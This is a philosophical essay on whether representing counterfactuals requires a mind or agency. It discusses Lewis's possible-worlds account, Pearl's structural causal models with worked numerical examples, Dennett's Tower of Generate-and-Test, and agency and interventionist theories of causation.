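# Whether representing counterfactuals requires a mind or agency

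## What does it mean to represent something that did not happen?

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened had some fact been different, such as "If the dam had held, the village would still be standing." People rely on such claims when they assign blame or choose between plans. *Counterfactuals* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019) describes how philosophers have used them to analyse causation, knowledge, ability and rational choice. A chess computer compares moves that it never makes, and natural selection, which nobody steers, produces organisms that look as though someone had weighed one design against another. These cases challenge the impression that representing an alternative to the actual world takes a mind. Whether only minds or agents can represent counterfactuals depends on what counts as representing, and on what something needs to qualify as a mind or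 an agent.

### The umbrella

A woman takes an umbrella to work. It rains, and she arrives dry. A colleague remarks that she took the umbrella because she would otherwise have got wet. The remark contains the counterfactual that if she had left it at home, she would have got wet.

The name "counterfactual" is slightly misleading, since the "if" part need not be false. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a doctor can say that if Jones had taken arsenic, he would show exactly the symptoms he is showing, and mean this as evidence that Jones did take it. The woman at her front door, still undecided about taking her umbrella, can likewise think that she would get wet without it. The wet walk becomes something that did not happen only once she has taken the umbrella.

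It is hard to say what makes the counterfactual true. We assume that the rain would still have fallen and that she would have walked the same way, but we cannot hold every other actual fact fixed, because one of those facts is that she arrived dry. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this difficulty in 1947. He suggested keeping only the facts that are "cotenable" with the change, but found that he could not say which facts those are without appealing to more counterfactuals. So anything that represents a counterfactual, brain or machine, must somehow settle which facts carry over into the alternative.

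One disciplined way to settle it is to use an intervention, a change to one variable that affects others only through that variable. Suppose that over 100 working days the woman carries her umbrella on the 30 when the forecast promises rain, that the forecast is always right, and that wind-blown rain soaks her anyway on 6 of those 30. On the other 70 days she walks without it and stays dry. Her diary shows her wet on 20 per cent of umbrella days and on none of the others, so umbrellas appear to make people wet. Now let a coin toss decide each morning whether she carries it, whatever the forecast. She can expect to get wet on 30 per cent of the days without the umbrella and 6 per cent of the days with it. Because the coin toss makes carrying the umbrella independent of the weather, the difference between these figures is the umbrella's own effect.

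The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* calls such a change "surgical". Hiding her umbrella and raincoat together would not qualify, because she might then get wet for lack of the coat. A rusted catch that keeps the umbrella shut would qualify, even though nobody did anything. Structural causal models make this idea computable. They are sets of equations that give each variable as a function of its causes and background factors.

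### From a glass to a decision

The colleague's "because" can be read in two ways. The woman may take the umbrella every day out of habit. It is still true that she would have got wet without it, but that fact played no part in her taking it. Or she may have thought about the wet walk and taken the umbrella to avoid it. On both readings there is a counterfactual about her, but only on the second does she represent one. People easily switch between the two readings without noticing, and intermediate cases make this easier still.

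A glass that nobody ever drops is still fragile. The obvious account of a disposition like fragility is a counterfactual: the glass would break if someone dropped it. David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) called this account "Simple indeed – but false" and credited the refutation to C. B. Martin, whose cases involve devices that give or take away a disposition at the moment of testing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) also covers a more everyday objection, that a glass in good packing material seems as fragile as ever but would not break if dropped. Some philosophers reply that the packed glass has lost the disposition to break when struck and kept only a disposition to break when struck without packing. On either view, which counterfactuals are true of a thing depends partly on its surroundings.

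The essay *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* makes the same point with an example from electronics. When a 1,000-ohm resistor is connected to a supply that holds the voltage at 1 volt, a current of 1 milliamp flows. When it is connected instead to a supply that holds the current at 1 milliamp, the voltage across it is 1 volt, so the readings are identical. But if a 2,000-ohm resistor replaced it, the current in the first circuit would drop to half a milliamp, while the voltage in the second would rise to 2 volts. This difference between the circuits is physical, and anyone can test it by swapping the resistor. Yet if nobody makes the swap, nothing in either circuit represents it. Counterfactuals can therefore be true of a thing that does not represent them.

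A thermostat has an internal state that varies with a condition and drives a response. The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes one kind in *Kinds of Minds* (1996), in which a spring made of two metals bends as the temperature changes, which typically leads to a signal that turns a heater on or off. If the room had been colder, the heater would have come on, but no part of the thermostat stands for a cold room while the room is warm. The encyclopedia entry *Mental Representation* reports a proposal that a representation must be able to stand for its object when the object is absent, which would rule out such devices. The mercury in a thermometer cannot do this, since it would be at another level if the temperature were different.

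The thermostat has no state that describes an alternative and could describe it wrongly. Its dial, set to 20 degrees in a room at 17, does in a sense stand for a temperature the room does not have. But the setting is a target, and a target cannot be wrong about the room. The thermostat also does not use the setting to work out how the room would be if the heater stayed off.

A chess program has states that represent moves it never makes. Suppose it can either capture a piece or retreat. It makes the capture on an internal copy of the board, generates the opponent's replies, scores the resulting positions, and gives the capture the score of the position after the opponent's best reply. Suppose that score is minus 3, because the reply wins a bishop. The retreat scores plus 0.5, so the program retreats. The minus 3 is about a capture that never happens on the real board. It can be wrong, for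 instance if the search stopped one move too early to find that the opponent loses the game by taking the bishop. It also affects which move the program makes, since the program would have captured if the score had been plus 2.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines representations as parts of a cognitive system that stand for or are about other entities. Two conditions make that definition strict enough to test. It must be possible for the state to be wrong about what it stands for, and the system must use the state because it stands for that thing. The chess score plainly meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second is more contentious, because a sceptic can say that minus 3 is about a lost bishop only for the programmers who read it that way. Philosophers call this borrowed meaning "derived", in contrast to the "original" meaning that a state has by itself.

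The woman who deliberates can do more with the thought of a wet walk than the program can do with its minus 3. She can ask whether getting wet matters today, remember that she keeps dry shoes at the office, wonder whether the rain will hold off, and give her reason if challenged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the philosophers of action Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson both stressed this capacity to treat a thought as a premise in practical reasoning. The program uses its score only to compare moves. Understanding in this sense seems to come in degrees, since we can imagine a program that uses its scores in more and more other inferences. It is not obvious when such a program would have everything the woman has, or whether it would still lack something, such as felt experience.

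### Trying things out, and not having to

It is possible to end up with the better of two options without representing either, by trying both and keeping the one that works. In his Tower of Generate-and-Test, Dennett arranges organisms by how they arrive at the better option.

Darwinian creatures are at the lowest level. Mutation and recombination produce variants blindly, and the better designs survive. Skinnerian creatures, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, also learn within a lifetime. They try one action after another, and reward or punishment changes how likely they are to repeat each one. Popperian creatures discard some actions before performing them. Their name comes from Karl Popper's remark that this arrangement "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, take tools for thinking from their culture, especially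 words. These tools improve both the options they generate and their ways of testing them.

A dog that turns back at the first drops of rain because it has twice been soaked at the far end of the park is behaving as a Skinnerian creature. It learned from outcomes that really happened. Natural selection also works on actual outcomes, since the variants that lost were real animals. In neither case does anything have to stand in for an outcome that never occurred. A dog that turns back on its very first visit, because some process in its brain has already run through the wet walk, is a Popperian creature. It never takes that walk, so something has to stand in for it.

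Dennett calls the place where a creature tries out actions before taking them an "inner environment". It must carry information about the outer environment, or the tryouts would be no better than chance at picking good actions. He points out that it does not have to be a replica, since a replica of a hot stove in the head would burn the replica of a finger there. A book about cockpit emergencies, for example, also lets pilots make their mistakes before take-off, though less vividly than a flight simulator does.

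His examples of such filtering may be too generous. One is the infant who will not crawl onto a sheet of glass over a drop, despite never having fallen. Another is the rat that avoids a food after a drug has made it vomit. Neither clearly involves a state that stands for an untried option. The infant may just be responding to a visible edge, much as a thermostat responds to cold. The rat may simply link the taste with unease, as Godfrey-Smith (2018) suggests of nematode worms, which also come to avoid food that made them sick. His *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* adds "Humean" creatures to the tower, which learn that one event predicts another without trial and error. Better evidence comes from rats that had wandered through a maze with no reward in it. When experimenters later put something valuable there, these rats found it much faster than newcomers did. They had evidently stored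 information without being rewarded for it, though this alone does not show that they compared routes before setting off.

Dennett warns against reading too much into his scheme. He writes that Popperian creatures need not ask themselves questions, and that they only operate as if they had. In a reply to the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck, Dennett (2019) called all four kinds deliberately oversimplified, "just cartoons". He also admitted that he had said too little about how one kind could evolve into the next. He accepted her observation that the early comparative psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan had thought a new kind of mind was necessary at about the step from Skinnerian to Popperian creatures.

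In *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away* (1975), Dennett argued that psychology must not explain intelligence by assuming it, and he took natural selection as the model of a theory that avoids doing so. He therefore has a reason to want the internal testing of options to require no intelligence. If it required an intelligent tester, it could not help to explain where intelligence comes from. This is a good argument about what an explanation of minds has to look like, but it does not establish that anything without a mind can represent an untried option.

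### How much of a mind, how much of an agent?

A mind, broadly, is a system with beliefs, desires or experiences, and a system can have one of these without the others. Dennett allows us to ascribe beliefs to a system wherever doing so successfully predicts its behaviour. A chess program easily meets that standard, since its opponents do well to suppose that it wants to win. Most philosophers who explain action by beliefs and desires also require internal states that really have the right content. Davidson held that only creatures with language have such attitudes. Experience is a separate matter. Regret, unlike pain, requires a thought about what would have happened otherwise. Dennett discusses a toad with a broken leg, which one may well take to be in pain, but nothing known about toads supports the idea that it regrets the foolish actions that got it hurt.

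"Agent" has an even broader range of meanings. In the loosest sense, anything that affects something else is an agent, including rain that soaks a coat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* observes that ants building a nest act in a sense in which a fire does not. The encyclopedia's entry on agency describes a proposal by Barandiaran and colleagues that even bacteria have "minimal agency", because they regulate their interactions with their surroundings to keep themselves going. This kind of agency doesn't require representing a goal, but it does require a metabolism, which rules out robots. Without that requirement, agency in a thin sense is the capacity to adjust behaviour to bring about outcomes, which a thermostat arguably has.

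Agency in the thick sense means acting for reasons one has. On the standard theory, an agent's beliefs, desires or intentions must cause the action in the right way and make sense of it from the agent's point of view. Harry Frankfurt argued that being a person also requires having desires about which desires to act on.

How we define "agent" can settle the debate in advance. If a thermostat is an agent, then saying that whatever represents counterfactuals is an agent commits us to very little. If an agent is by definition something that acts on beliefs about what its options would lead to, then every agent represents alternatives, and no experiment could show otherwise. The claim worth arguing about is the converse, that only something that has beliefs or acts for reasons could represent what did not happen.

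### Three questions in one

Even with the terms defined, the question of whether counterfactuals require a mind or agency combines three separate questions. Do interventions depend on agents? Does representing them require a mind? Does selecting for one property, rather than another that accompanies it, require a mind?

In an imaginary town, every umbrella with steel ribs is black and every umbrella with flimsy ribs is red. After a winter of storms, only black umbrellas are left. It seems natural to say that the storms selected for strength and not colour, since a flimsy black umbrella would have broken and a strong red one would have lasted. One morning in the same town, a rusted catch keeps a woman's umbrella shut, and a program on her phone calculates how wet she would get without it.

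The philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price in effect held that interventions depend on agents, because they explained causes as means by which a free agent could bring about effects. If they were right, the catch would count as an intervention only because it resembles something a person might do. The phone program could still represent what would happen if the woman left her umbrella behind. That alternative includes an agent, but a representation of an agent's action need not belong to an agent.

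Or suppose that only minds can represent alternatives, so the program's output means something only to the woman who reads it. The catch would still keep the umbrella shut, and the storms would still break flimsy umbrellas and leave strong ones intact, because neither the catch nor the storms have to represent anything to do this.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot favour one of two traits that always occur together, because it has no mind. If he was right and his argument also applies to storms, it is a mistake to say that the storms selected for strength. The phone program could still represent something, because the programmers who built it could have had wetness in mind. It also would not follow that somebody had to jam the catch.

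The question about selection bears on the question about representation only if we add a premise such as teleosemantics, the view that a state represents whatever it was selected to help its users deal with. Someone who accepts teleosemantics and agrees with Fodor about selection will find it hard to explain how blind evolution could have given any animal a thought about rain in particular, let alone about rain that never fell.

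## Can a mechanical procedure work out what would have happened?

The program on the woman's phone, which calculates how wet she would get without her umbrella, can be right only if something determines what would have happened. The two main accounts of what determines this come from David Lewis, who compared whole possible worlds, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who changes one equation in a set and solves the set again, which a machine can do.

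### Nearest worlds

A possible world is a way things might have been, complete in every detail. On Lewis's account, "If she had left her umbrella at home, she would have got wet" is true when she gets wet in the worlds where she leaves it at home and everything else is as much like our world as possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), possible-worlds accounts of counterfactuals developed in the 1970s, when Lewis's theory of causation was also becoming popular. On that theory, roughly, one event causes a second if the second would not have happened without the first.

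The restriction to the nearest worlds explains why adding a detail to the "if" part of a counterfactual can reverse its conclusion. If the woman had left her umbrella at home, she would have got wet. If she had left it at home and a neighbour had driven her to work, she would have stayed dry. If the neighbour's car had also had no roof, she would have got wet. The first of these counterfactuals is true because it covers only the nearest worlds in which she leaves the umbrella at home. Nobody offered her a lift in our world, so she does not get one in those worlds either. If it covered every such world, it would be false, since she gets a lift in some of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such runs of sentences Sobel sequences, after the philosopher Howard Sobel.

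This account depends heavily on what counts as resemblance. W. V. Quine imagined Julius Caesar in command during the Korean War. In a conversation about Caesar's brutality, it sounds right to say he would have used the atom bomb, while catapults sound right in a conversation about his weapons. Most philosophers conclude that context helps determine which worlds are relevant, though it is hard to spell out how.

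Deterministic laws of nature would raise another difficulty. Suppose the state of the universe long ago, together with the laws, made it certain that the woman would take her umbrella. Then any world where she leaves it behind must either break one of our laws or have a different history all the way back. Lewis accepted a small local breach, or "miracle", shortly before the choice. In *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, Gallow objects that both options seem wrong, because if the woman had chosen differently, no law would have been broken and the early universe would have been just as it was. Gallow proposes an account meant to avoid both the miracle and the different history.

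Even if Lewis was right about what makes a counterfactual true, he gave no procedure for finding out whether one is true. Nobody can fully describe one possible world, let alone rank all of them by how closely they resemble ours. A program could use a ranking of a few simplified worlds, but somebody would have to supply it.

### Equations in place of worlds

Pearl's account needs much less. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines a structural causal model as having four parts. The first is a set of background variables, whose values come from outside the model. The second is the set of variables the model is meant to explain. The third is a function for each explained variable, which gives its value from some of the other explained variables and the background variables. The fourth is a probability for each combination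 of background values. Once the background values are set, the functions determine the values of all the explained variables.

Pearl, Madelyn Glymour and Nicholas Jewell give a small example in their textbook *Causal Inference in Statistics*. A school assigns students by lot to different amounts of time in an after-school programme. X is a student's time in the programme, H is the amount of homework the student does, and Y is the student's exam score. All three are in standard deviations above the average, so a student with Y = 1 scored one standard deviation better than average. The equations are:

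X = U1  
H = 0.5X + U2  
Y = 0.7X + 0.4H + U3

U1 is the random draw. U2 covers everything else that affects how much homework a student does, and U3 covers everything else that affects the score, such as talent or a good night's sleep. The equals sign works in only one direction, from cause to effect. Doing more homework raises a student's score, but a clerical error that raises the score doesn't change how much homework the student did.

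An intervention replaces one of these equations with a constant. Pearl writes do(H = 2) for replacing "H = 0.5X + U2" with "H = 2" and leaving the other equations unchanged. Time in the programme then no longer affects homework, though it still affects the score directly. The notation does not specify who or what makes the change, and the philosopher James Woodward's definition of an intervention does not mention human beings.

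A student called Joe has X = 0.5, H = 1 and Y = 1.5. To work out what he would have scored if H had been 2, the textbook uses three steps, which it calls abduction, action and prediction.

Abduction uses what we know about Joe to work out his background factors. The first equation gives U1 = 0.5. The second gives

U2 = 1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75

and the third gives

U3 = 1.5 − (0.7 × 0.5) − (0.4 × 1) = 1.5 − 0.35 − 0.4 = 0.75.

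Joe does more homework than we would expect from his time in the programme, and he scores better than we would expect from his programme time and homework together.

Action is the step that changes the model. We delete the equation for H and write H = 2.

Prediction solves the changed model with Joe's own background factors:

Y = (0.7 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 2) + 0.75 = 0.35 + 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.9.

Joe would have scored 1.9 instead of 1.5. His U2 made no difference because we removed the only equation that contained it. U2 would matter if we asked about the programme instead. Had X been 1, Joe's homework would have been 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25, and his score would have been 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.95. We can check the method by setting H to its actual value of 1, which gives Joe's actual score of 1.5. The textbook calls this requirement the consistency rule.

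If we know less about Joe, perhaps only his exam score, many combinations of background factors will fit. Abduction then assigns each combination a probability given the evidence, and prediction averages over them. The steps are otherwise the same.

This procedure partly solves Goodman's problem of which facts carry over into the alternative. Joe's background factors and every equation except the deleted one carry over. His actual score does not, because we recompute it. Deleting an equation also amounts to a tidy version of Lewis's miracle, and the textbook uses the word "miracle", in quotation marks, for whatever might have made Joe do more homework.

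But the procedure derives particular counterfactuals from general causal knowledge, not from facts that have no causal content. The 0.4 in the last equation already means that an extra standard deviation of homework would raise the score by 0.4 if nothing else relevant changed, so someone who doubts all claims about what would have happened will doubt the equation too.

In *Structural counterfactuals*, Pearl claims that his account is more economical and conceptually clearer than possible worlds, with simpler algorithms. It is economical in that three short equations give an answer for every student and every amount of homework. Pearl also claims that the model emulates how people produce and judge counterfactual sentences, but the fact that the arithmetic works does not support this psychological claim.

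### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl arranges questions about causes on a ladder with three rungs. The first, association, covers what we can expect when we observe something. The second, intervention, covers what would happen if something changed a variable. The third, counterfactuals, covers what would have happened in a case where we already know what did happen. People often use almost the same words for all three kinds of question, but the answers can differ.

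Suppose we know only that a student at Joe's school has H = 2. Students who do that much homework have usually spent more time in the programme as well. If the background factors follow a normal distribution, these students' average programme time, X, is 1, so we should expect a score of (0.7 × 1) + (0.4 × 2) = 1.5. If the school instead picks a student at random and sets their H to 2, we should expect their programme time to be average, which is 0, and their score to be only 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Joe would have scored 1.9 with H = 2, because we know how much time he spent in the programme and that something else about him adds 0.75 to his score.

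Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical example in which the answers support opposite conclusions. Scaled up to 10,000 patients, the example includes 2,500 who have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug saves every resistant patient who takes it and kills everyone else who does. Without the drug, 70 per cent of resistant patients and 30 per cent of the others survive. Doctors cannot see resistance, but they tend to prescribe the drug for high blood pressure, which in this example only resistant patients have.

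The doctors treat 2,900 patients, of whom 2,150 (74 per cent) survive. Of the 7,100 they do not treat, 2,270 (32 per cent) survive. If all 10,000 had to take the drug, 2,500 would survive, and if nobody took it, 4,000 would. A randomised trial would therefore find that the drug does harm on average, although anyone who looked only at the records would think it helps.

A widow whose husband died untreated asks instead whether the drug would have saved him. It would have saved 105 of the 4,830 untreated patients who died, or about 2 per cent. No trial can measure this figure directly, because it would have to treat people who had already died untreated. The do-operator cannot express the widow's question either, because it describes what happens in a population after a change, while she is asking about people picked out by what happened to them without the change.

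### Two boxes that no experiment can tell apart

In general, running more experiments cannot answer the widow's question, even indirectly. Two simple models show why.

Two hypothetical sealed boxes each have a button, a lamp and a hidden fair coin that a mechanism tosses once per trial. X is 1 if someone presses the button, Y is 1 if the lamp lights, and U is 1 if the coin lands heads. In box A the coin alone controls the lamp, so Y = U. In box B the lamp lights when exactly one of X and U is 1 (Y = X xor U), so pressing the button reverses the coin's effect on the lamp.

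| Coin | Box A, button not pressed | Box A, button pressed | Box B, button not pressed | Box B, button pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tails (U = 0) | off | off | off | on |
| Heads (U = 1) | on | on | on | off |

Each column contains one "on" and one "off", so in both boxes the lamp lights half the time whether or not you press the button. You can't tell the boxes apart by pressing the button, however many times you try, or by watching someone else toss another coin to decide whether to press.

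Suppose that on one trial nobody presses the button and the lamp stays off, so X = 0 and Y = 0. Would the lamp have lit if someone had pressed? We can use the same steps as for Joe. In box A, Y = 0 means that U = 0. We set X to 1, but the lamp still depends only on the coin, so it would have stayed off. In box B, 0 = 0 xor U, so U = 0. Setting X to 1 gives Y = 1 xor 0 = 1, so the lamp would have lit. The answer to this counterfactual therefore differs between the boxes, even though every intervention gives the same probabilities in both.

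Bareinboim and colleagues use a nearly identical pair of models to describe a patient who took a treatment and died. In the first model, the patient would have died anyway. In the second, the patient would have survived without the treatment. A trial would find under either model that the treatment makes no difference to the death rate, but the treatment killed this patient only under the second.

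Their causal hierarchy theorem generalises the point. For almost every structural causal model, complete information about one rung does not answer some questions on the rungs above it. "Almost every" means that if we drew a model at random, from any distribution that spreads its probability smoothly over the possible models, the chance of drawing an exception would be zero.

There are exceptions. If a coin flip determines whether a switch is on, and the lamp is lit exactly when the switch is on, then experiments settle every counterfactual about the lamp, because there is no hidden variation on which two models could differ. Such cases matter more than the phrase "probability zero" suggests, because engineers build switches to work every time rather than picking them at random. Even if a switch fails once in a thousand presses, models that fit the experiments can differ very little about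 an ordinary press. So the theorem does not establish how often experiments will fall short in practice.

Counterfactual questions can still be answered by other means. If we learn that pressing the button never turns the lamp off, we can exclude box B. We could also open the box and trace the wires. If the "coin" is a random number stored in a computer, a tester can rerun the same trial with the button pressed, which nobody can do for a patient who has died.

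Even a brilliant person with unlimited computing power cannot work out what the lamp would have done from the results of the experiments on the sealed boxes, because those results leave out information about the mechanism. A simple program that has the wiring diagram can work it out. The ladder therefore shouldn't be read as a scale of intelligence with imagination at the top, although Bareinboim and colleagues encourage that reading by calling causal reasoning perhaps one of the hallmarks of human intelligence.

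### When the causes should change too

The procedure always cuts the altered variable off from its usual causes. Once we set Joe's homework to 2, it no longer depends on his time in the programme. Fisher (2017), in *Causal counterfactuals are not interventionist counterfactuals*, calls a theory "strictly interventionistic" if it evaluates every counterfactual this way, and offers a class of counterexamples to such theories. They include most of the causal-model theories that have attracted attention.

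A case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Frank Jackson illustrates what the cut can leave out. A thrill-seeking friend sits on the edge of a high roof with no net below, then climbs down safely. It seems true that if she had jumped, she would have died. But she is not suicidal, so it also seems true that if she had jumped, she would have made sure there was a net and would have lived.

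We can model this with two variables. N is 1 if there is a net and 0 if not, and J is 1 if she jumps and 0 if not. She jumps only when there is a net, so J = N. She dies if J = 1 and N = 0. In fact there is no net and she doesn't jump, so both are 0. Pearl's procedure deletes J = N and sets J to 1. There is still no net, so she dies. To conclude that she would live, we must keep J = N and reason back from the jump to the net that would have led to it, which philosophers call backtracking. Both answers are sensible, but Pearl's procedure gives only the first.

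The cut also creates a problem for modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer C from A and "if A, then C". In a simple circuit, a switch closes a relay, which lights a lamp. The switch is on, the relay is closed and the lamp is lit. To evaluate the sentence "If the relay had been closed, then if the switch had been off, the lamp would have been lit", the procedure first sets the relay to closed, which disconnects it from the switch, and then turns the switch off. The lamp stays lit, so the sentence is true. Since the relay really is closed, modus ponens implies that the lamp would have been lit if the switch had been off. But in the original circuit, turning off the switch opens the relay and the lamp goes out. R. A. Briggs found a counterexample to modus ponens within a strictly interventionist framework, and Fisher responds to it.

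None of this shows that backtracking needs a mind, since a program could leave all the equations alone and look for the smallest change in background factors that would make the friend jump. In *Counterlegal dependence and causation's arrows* (2017), Fisher credits Eric Hiddleston's causal-model theory with handling backtracking well. The theory does badly on "counterlegals", which are counterfactuals about what would happen if a law of nature failed, while Lewis's account handles counterlegals well and backtracking badly. Fisher starts from Hiddleston's theory and takes steps towards one that covers both. So Fisher's objection counts against treating every counterfactual as a question about an intervention, but leaves open whether some other procedure could do better. Any such procedure would still need a way to tell which reading a speaker intends.

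### What the arithmetic does not supply

No step of Joe's calculation requires understanding schools. A clerk who has never heard of an exam could do it, and so could a spreadsheet. If representing a counterfactual only means correctly answering a question about what would have happened, it does not require a mind, at least once somebody has provided the model.

Working out what would have happened takes more than obeying the equations. Bareinboim and colleagues write of "Nature" working out the value of each variable, and they chose the word to keep the system separate from the person who models it. The school could obey the three equations even if nobody had written them down. But it would run them only once for Joe, with the homework he actually did. To work out the score he would have got if his homework had been different, something must keep a record of what happened, infer Joe's background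 factors from it, and run an altered copy of the equations.

Somebody also has to choose the variables. *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* points out that a few numbers about a circuit are enough to answer many questions about its voltages and currents. A list that mixed questions about voltage with questions about the weight of the parts and the number of protons in a wire would need separate information for each. So the circuit itself makes some sets of variables better choices than others, though something still has to care about voltages in the first place.

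The equations are usually even harder to find. Bareinboim and colleagues think that finding a complete and reasonable model is "essentially hopeless" in many practical settings, although molecular biologists and physicists sometimes can. Machines can do part of this work by recovering fragments of a causal diagram from observations, given certain assumptions, but they usually start from a list of variables that a person has drawn up.

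The arithmetic in Joe's example leaves its users to interpret the numbers, and the textbook makes a small mistake in doing so. It describes the change from H = 1 to H = 2 as Joe doubling his homework, but H counts standard deviations above the average. If the average student does 5 hours a week and the standard deviation is 2 hours, Joe went from 7 hours to 9, which is far from double. A reader who knows what homework is can notice this mistake, which the calculation can't make because it involves only the numbers 1 and 2, not hours or homework.

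For the same reason, nothing in the calculation makes it about Joe. We could relabel X as rainfall, H as the level of a river and Y as the size of a harvest, and the working would stay the same. So the 1.9, like the chess program's minus 3, may have only derived meaning. A defender of the machine would have to find something in how it is built or used that ties Y to exams rather than harvests.

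## Does the idea of an intervention depend on there being agents?

The word "intervention" suggests somebody who intervenes. Some philosophers hold that we get both the idea of changing one thing to alter another and the idea of a cause from our own actions.

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright defended a view of this kind in 1971. Buzzoni (2014) quotes the main passages in *The Agency Theory of Causality, Anthropomorphism, and Simultaneity*. Von Wright held that we establish a causal connection between two factors once we are satisfied that we can make one appear or fail to appear by manipulating the other. He also discussed closed systems, which outside influences do not disturb. He thought we can support the claim that a system is closed only if an agent outside it can put it into its starting state when the agent feels sure that it would not have got there by itself.

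Von Wright accepted that "the concept of causation presupposes the concept of freedom", because we come to grasp cause and effect only through the idea of doing things. He did not think that causes themselves need agents to exist, and he wrote that it would be misleading to say that causation presupposes freedom. On this view, a falling branch could break a window in a world without people, but nobody who lacked the idea of doing something could understand the branch as the cause.

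### The barometer and the storm

In *Causation as a Secondary Quality* (1993), Menzies and Price defined causation in terms of action. On their definition, one event, A, causes another, B, if and only if a free agent could use bringing about A as an effective means of bringing about B. An effective means makes its end more likely, in a sense they defined using "agent probability". The agent probability of B given A is the probability that B would have if an agent chose to make A happen and A's usual causes played no part.

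A barometer illustrates their idea. Suppose that the air pressure is low on 20 out of 100 days, and that storms follow on 16 of those days but on only 4 of the other 80. The barometer's needle points to "low" exactly when the pressure is low. Storms therefore follow on 80 per cent of the days when the needle is low and on 5 per cent of the rest, as though the needle caused them.

Now suppose the barometer's owner moves the needle by hand, on days she picks without regard to the weather. We should expect storms on 20 per cent of the days when she sets it to "low", the same rate as for all days. The agent probability of a storm is no higher than its ordinary probability, so the needle is not a cause of storms. If she could lower the air pressure itself, and storms followed 80 per cent of the time, the pressure would count as a cause.

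An obvious objection is that "bringing about" already means causing. Menzies and Price answered with a comparison to colour. On one traditional theory, a thing is red if it would look red to a normal observer in standard conditions. This theory also seems circular, but we can teach someone what "looks red" means by pointing at tomatoes and postboxes. Similarly, they argued, we can learn what "bringing about" is before we have any causal concepts, because from an early age we all have direct experience of doing one thing and thereby achieving another.

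Menzies and Price also used the comparison with colour to answer the worry that their theory implies that there are no causes where there are no people. Sunsets were red before anything had eyes, because when we describe ancient sunsets we apply the standards we have now. They thought we can talk about causes in a world without agents in the same way.

### Free acts that mislead

Woodward, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulability theories, argues that freedom is the wrong requirement for an intervention. Suppose a barometer's owner checks the air pressure every morning and freely chooses to set the needle to "low" on low-pressure days. Nobody forces her, and her choice may even be uncaused. But storms follow on 80 per cent of the days when she sets the needle to "low", so a theory that requires only a free choice would wrongly count the needle as a cause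 of storms.

We could add that the free act must not be correlated with other causes of the effect, and some of Price's earlier work suggests a condition like this. Woodward replies that such a condition has little to do with freedom as people usually understand it. The condition is also not enough. Suppose a doctor draws lots to decide which patients get a drug, and 60 per cent of those who get it recover, against 40 per cent of those who get nothing. The drug is useless, and sugar pills would have done equally well, because the experience of being treated is what helps the patients. The doctor's free act does cause the extra recoveries, but not through any effect of the drug itself.

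Causes that nobody can manipulate raise a different problem. Menzies and Price discussed the claim that friction between continental plates caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake. Nobody can move a continental plate, but seismologists can build simulations of plates and move those. Menzies and Price argued that the real plates resemble the simulated ones in their intrinsic and, in their view, non-causal features, and that this resemblance entitles us to extend the word "cause" to the real ones.

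Woodward points out that small models often fail to "scale up", because processes that hardly matter in a laboratory can become important over hundreds of kilometres. A model resembles the real fault in the relevant way only if the same causal processes are at work in both. If so, Menzies and Price rely on a causal notion they have not explained through our experience of acting.

They considered saying instead that people would produce earthquakes if they were able to move the plates. They rejected this answer for reasons similar to those that make trouble for the simple account of fragility, where a test can interfere with the thing it is meant to test. Woodward also objects that the very early universe was too hot for atoms to exist, let alone anything we would recognise as an agent, so it is hard to know what to imagine when we suppose that people were there adjusting things.

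### Four conditions

Woodward defines an intervention by what the change must be like, regardless of who or what makes it. Suppose we want to know whether X causes Y. A process I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions, listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry.

1. I is the only cause of X, so it completely overrides whatever normally determines X. If the barometer's owner nudges the needle while the air pressure is still moving it, she fails this condition.
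2. I does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X. The doctor's treatment fails here, because being treated helps patients whether or not the drug does.
3. I does not itself result from anything that affects Y by a route that bypasses X. The owner who checks the air pressure fails here, since the pressure influences both her choice and the storm.
4. I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, except for those on the path from I through X to Y. A doctor who also moves the treated patients to a quieter ward fails this one.

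None of these conditions mentions a person, a choice or a purpose. The rusted catch that keeps an umbrella shut can meet all four, but whether it meets the third depends on when it sticks. If it sticks only on damp days, the weather affects the woman both directly and through the umbrella, so the catch fails the condition, as does the owner who checks the air pressure. If it rusted solid last winter and now sticks every day, it meets the condition. Scientists call natural changes of the right kind "natural experiments".

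An act can be free without being an intervention, and some interventions are not acts. Strandin (2020), in *Taking Control*, describes manipulation and intervention as overlapping concepts, neither of which contains the other.

Woodward doesn't even require an intervention to be physically possible. The moon's gravity causes the tides, but any body massive enough to shift the moon might also pull on the oceans directly, which would break the second condition. He thinks the claim about the moon is still legitimate, because we can use Newtonian theory to work out how the tides would behave if the moon's pull alone were different. On his account, we need well-founded theories that let us answer such questions.

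The moon caused tides before Newton worked out why it does. The sensible reading is therefore that having a theory entitles us to claim that the moon causes tides, but the claim is true because of how the oceans would respond to an intervention on the moon. On this reading, causation doesn't depend on agents, even though only someone who knows things can have a theory.

### The price of leaving agents out

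All four conditions use the notion of a cause, so Woodward cannot explain causation in terms that do not presuppose it, as Menzies and Price hoped to do. He accepts this. He even says that critics who accused manipulability theories of circularity understated their case, because an intervention must cause a change in X and also meet several other causal conditions.

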